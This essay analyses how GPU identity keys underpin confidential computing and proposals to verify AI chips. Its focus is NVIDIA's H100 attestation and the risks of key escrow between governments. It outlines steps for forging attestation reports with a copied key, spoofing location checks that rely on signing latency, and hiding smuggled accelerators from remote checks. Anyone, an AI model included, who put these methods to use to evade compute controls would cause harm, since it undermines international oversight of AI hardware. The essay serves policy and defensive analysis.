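NVIDIA's GPUs use their keys mainly for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the operator of the server. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists prompts, training data and model weights among the data protected on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms. The customer's virtual machine checks the GPU's identity and agrees on a temporary encryption key with it before sending any of this data. An operator with a copy of a GPU's private identity key could put another computer in the GPU's place and receive the model weights. The operator couldn't decrypt sessions it had recorded earlier, because the session keys don't come from the identity key.

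Proposals to verify AI chips rely on the same signature. They would have a chip sign a statement about where it is, who has it or what it is running, so that a regulator or another country can check the answer from a distance. For an H100, somebody with the private key could forge a report on a laptop as follows:

1. The forger obtains the GPU's identity certificate, which Nertney says NVIDIA's identity service supplies for a given chip identifier.
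2. The forger generates a new attestation key and certifies it with the copied identity key.
3. The forger copies the approved measurements, which are hashes of the correct firmware and settings, from the reference files that NVIDIA provides to verifiers.
4. The forger adds the verifier's random number and signs the report.

NVIDIA's attestation service would find a valid certificate chain, a fresh random number and approved firmware in the laptop's report. The service stores each random number for 24 hours and rejects a second report that uses the same number for the same GPU. This stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but the laptop can sign a new one each time. A central service could look for a GPU that seems to be in two places at once, although Nertney doesn't list such a check. A customer who verifies reports locally sees too few of them to notice the duplicate.

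#### Location

Wccftech reports that NVIDIA has developed optional software that uses GPU telemetry to show customers which country their GPUs are in, along with the GPUs' health and integrity. This suits a company that wants to track its own equipment, but one that has smuggled its GPUs would not install it. A compulsory check therefore needs evidence that the owner can't forge, or withhold without being noticed.

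One approach is to time the chip's answer. A trusted server sends a random number and measures how long the signature takes to come back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so

distance ≤ 150 km × (*t* − *s*)

where *t* is the total time in milliseconds and *s* is the time the chip needs to sign. If *t* is 25 and *s* is 20, the chip is at most 750 km away.

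The calculation limits the distance to whatever computer has the key. A smuggler with a copy of the key can leave a laptop in the approved city and ship the accelerator abroad. The laptop may not even have to be in the right region. If it signs in 0.1 milliseconds instead of 20, it can be 3,735 km away and still answer in time. These signing times are invented, but a verifier has to allow for the slowest genuine chip, so any faster computer with the key can be farther away and still pass.

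#### Ownership and use

Suppose a company has registered 10,000 accelerators, and each must sign a challenge every three months. The company sells 500 of them to a banned buyer but keeps copies of their keys on a server, which signs the challenges in their place. The inspector still receives 10,000 valid signatures. Counting the hardware at the data center would reveal the gap, but remote checks are appealing in large part because they avoid such visits.

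A copied device key can also make reports of a chip's use unreliable. If a chip has to sign a record of the software it ran, the original can run a forbidden training job while a copy with the same key signs a record of something harmless. The verifier would need other evidence, such as the building's power consumption, to detect this.

### One stolen archive or many opened chips

A private key for the type of signature the H100 uses is 48 bytes long, so an archive of keys for a million GPUs would be 48 MB, small enough for a thief to carry on any memory stick on sale.

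Extracting keys from the chips is much slower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has ten workbenches, needs two days per chip and succeeds four times out of five. It would obtain

10 × 365 / 2 × 0.8 = 1,460

keys a year. A million keys would take about 685 years. To hide 10,000 smuggled accelerators, the laboratory would need nearly seven years, and it would have to extract the keys without ruining the chips. If extraction destroys the chip, the smuggler gains an identity but has no accelerator left to hide behind it.

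A key extracted from a chip can still be useful after the chip is destroyed. If cloud customers accept a signature from any genuine H100, a dishonest operator could use one extracted key to deceive many of them until NVIDIA revoked the certificate. The damage from one key therefore depends on whether verifiers expect a particular chip.

NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its confidential computing is designed to withstand. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package difficult and likely to damage the GPU permanently. The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a curious administrator, but less so for checks on a government, which could own thousands of the chips, employ specialists and destroy dozens while learning how to attack them.

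Software flaws could also remove most of the difference in speed. Researchers extracted the root seed from AMD's Milan processors without opening the machine. If an accelerator had a similar flaw, its owner could run the attack on every accelerator in a data center and might have all 10,000 keys within days. On-chip generation would still protect chips that the attacker couldn't reach, but it wouldn't protect a verifier from the chips' owner.

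The two kinds of theft also call for different repairs, which NVIDIA can make only if it discovers the theft. After a few extractions, it can revoke the affected certificates. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports the status of a device certificate in real time. After the theft of an archive, revoking the affected certificates would leave a million genuine GPUs without a usable identity, and NVIDIA couldn't issue new keys because the identity key in the fuses is permanent. It would probably have to tolerate known copies for a while, much as Google still accepts older phones with factory keys.

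### Governments that distrust each other

Suppose one country is home to the maker, another has bought the chips, and the two agree to let the chips report on themselves. The maker's government may be able to order the company to cooperate in secret, and the buyer's government may try to break into the company's network. The table shows what the maker's government could do through such orders.

| Design | Chips already sold | Future chips |
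|---|---|---|
| On-chip generation | Have false identities certified and real ones revoked, but not sign as an existing chip | Have the random number generator rigged |
| Injection, with all copies deleted | Same | Have the provisioner keep copies |
| Injection or a shared seed, with copies kept | Also sign as any existing chip | Same |

The buyer's government can dissect the chips and might find a rigged generator, although the dopant attack shows how hard the search could be. If a provisioner is instead ordered to start keeping copies of the keys, the chips from before and after the order are identical, so the buyer's government would depend on inspecting the factory or on a leak from inside the company.

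Copies of device keys would also make genuine reports less credible. A maker's government that held copies could forge reports showing that the buyer's chips ran forbidden software. The buyer's government could also run forbidden software and dismiss a genuine report as a forgery. A third country could not tell which government was lying. Generating the keys on the chip makes a claim of forgery less convincing, if the third country believes the maker's account of what happens in the factory. NVIDIA's descriptions of its keys are too brief and inconsistent to help much in such a dispute.

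The buyer's government would gain most from stealing an archive of the keys in its own chips, since it could then ship the chips anywhere and use copies of the keys to report in their place. If the maker has no archive, the government might try to steal a CA's signing key instead and use it to certify false keys. NVIDIA retains the H100's public keys, so it could reject a certified key that was not on its list. Nertney's account of the attestation service describes a check that the certificates lead to NVIDIA's root, but mentions no such lookup. Two governments could agree on a list of public keys when the chips are delivered and accept no others.

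The governments could also contribute to the keys themselves. If each added a random number in the joint generation protocol for login tokens, which guards against a rigged generator, the key would be

*d* = *w* + *v*₁ + *v*₂

modulo *n*, where *w* is the chip's own random number, which neither government would have. Both governments would need equipment or observers at the factory.

Caliptra's field entropy would fit this situation because neither side could compute the chip's local key from its own secret alone. It would require no change to the factory. Both governments would have to watch the enrollment. Otherwise the maker's government could enroll a laptop instead of the chip, or the buyer's government could present a chip whose secrets it had already extracted.

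Separate certificates are easier to arrange but give less protection. BlueField-3 has room for a customer's own certificate chain, so a second government could certify the device's key. NVIDIA doesn't support this for the external roots of trust in its switch trays, which accept only NVIDIA's certificates. Where a second certificate is possible, it reduces the power of NVIDIA's CA but doesn't make a copied private key any less dangerous. The Open Compute Project draft on buyers' certificates excludes revocation, so the second government would have to organize that itself.

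NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues against giving any government special access to the company's chips, and cites the Clipper chip and its escrowed keys as a failure to learn from. An archive of identity keys would let its holder impersonate chips, rather than eavesdrop as Clipper's keys would have, but the same objection would apply. NVIDIA could answer part of that objection by publishing which party generates the keys and how it confirms that the copies have been destroyed.

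Even if on-chip key generation were perfect, whoever controlled revocation would still have power over the chips' users. NVIDIA's attestation service rejects a GPU if any certificate in its chain has been revoked, so a government that controlled NVIDIA could make another country's GPUs fail attestation. The GPUs would keep running ordinary jobs, but customers who relied on the service would stop trusting them with confidential jobs. A verifier in the buyer's country could keep its own list of accepted chips and ignore NVIDIA's revocations, but it would then need another way to learn about stolen keys.
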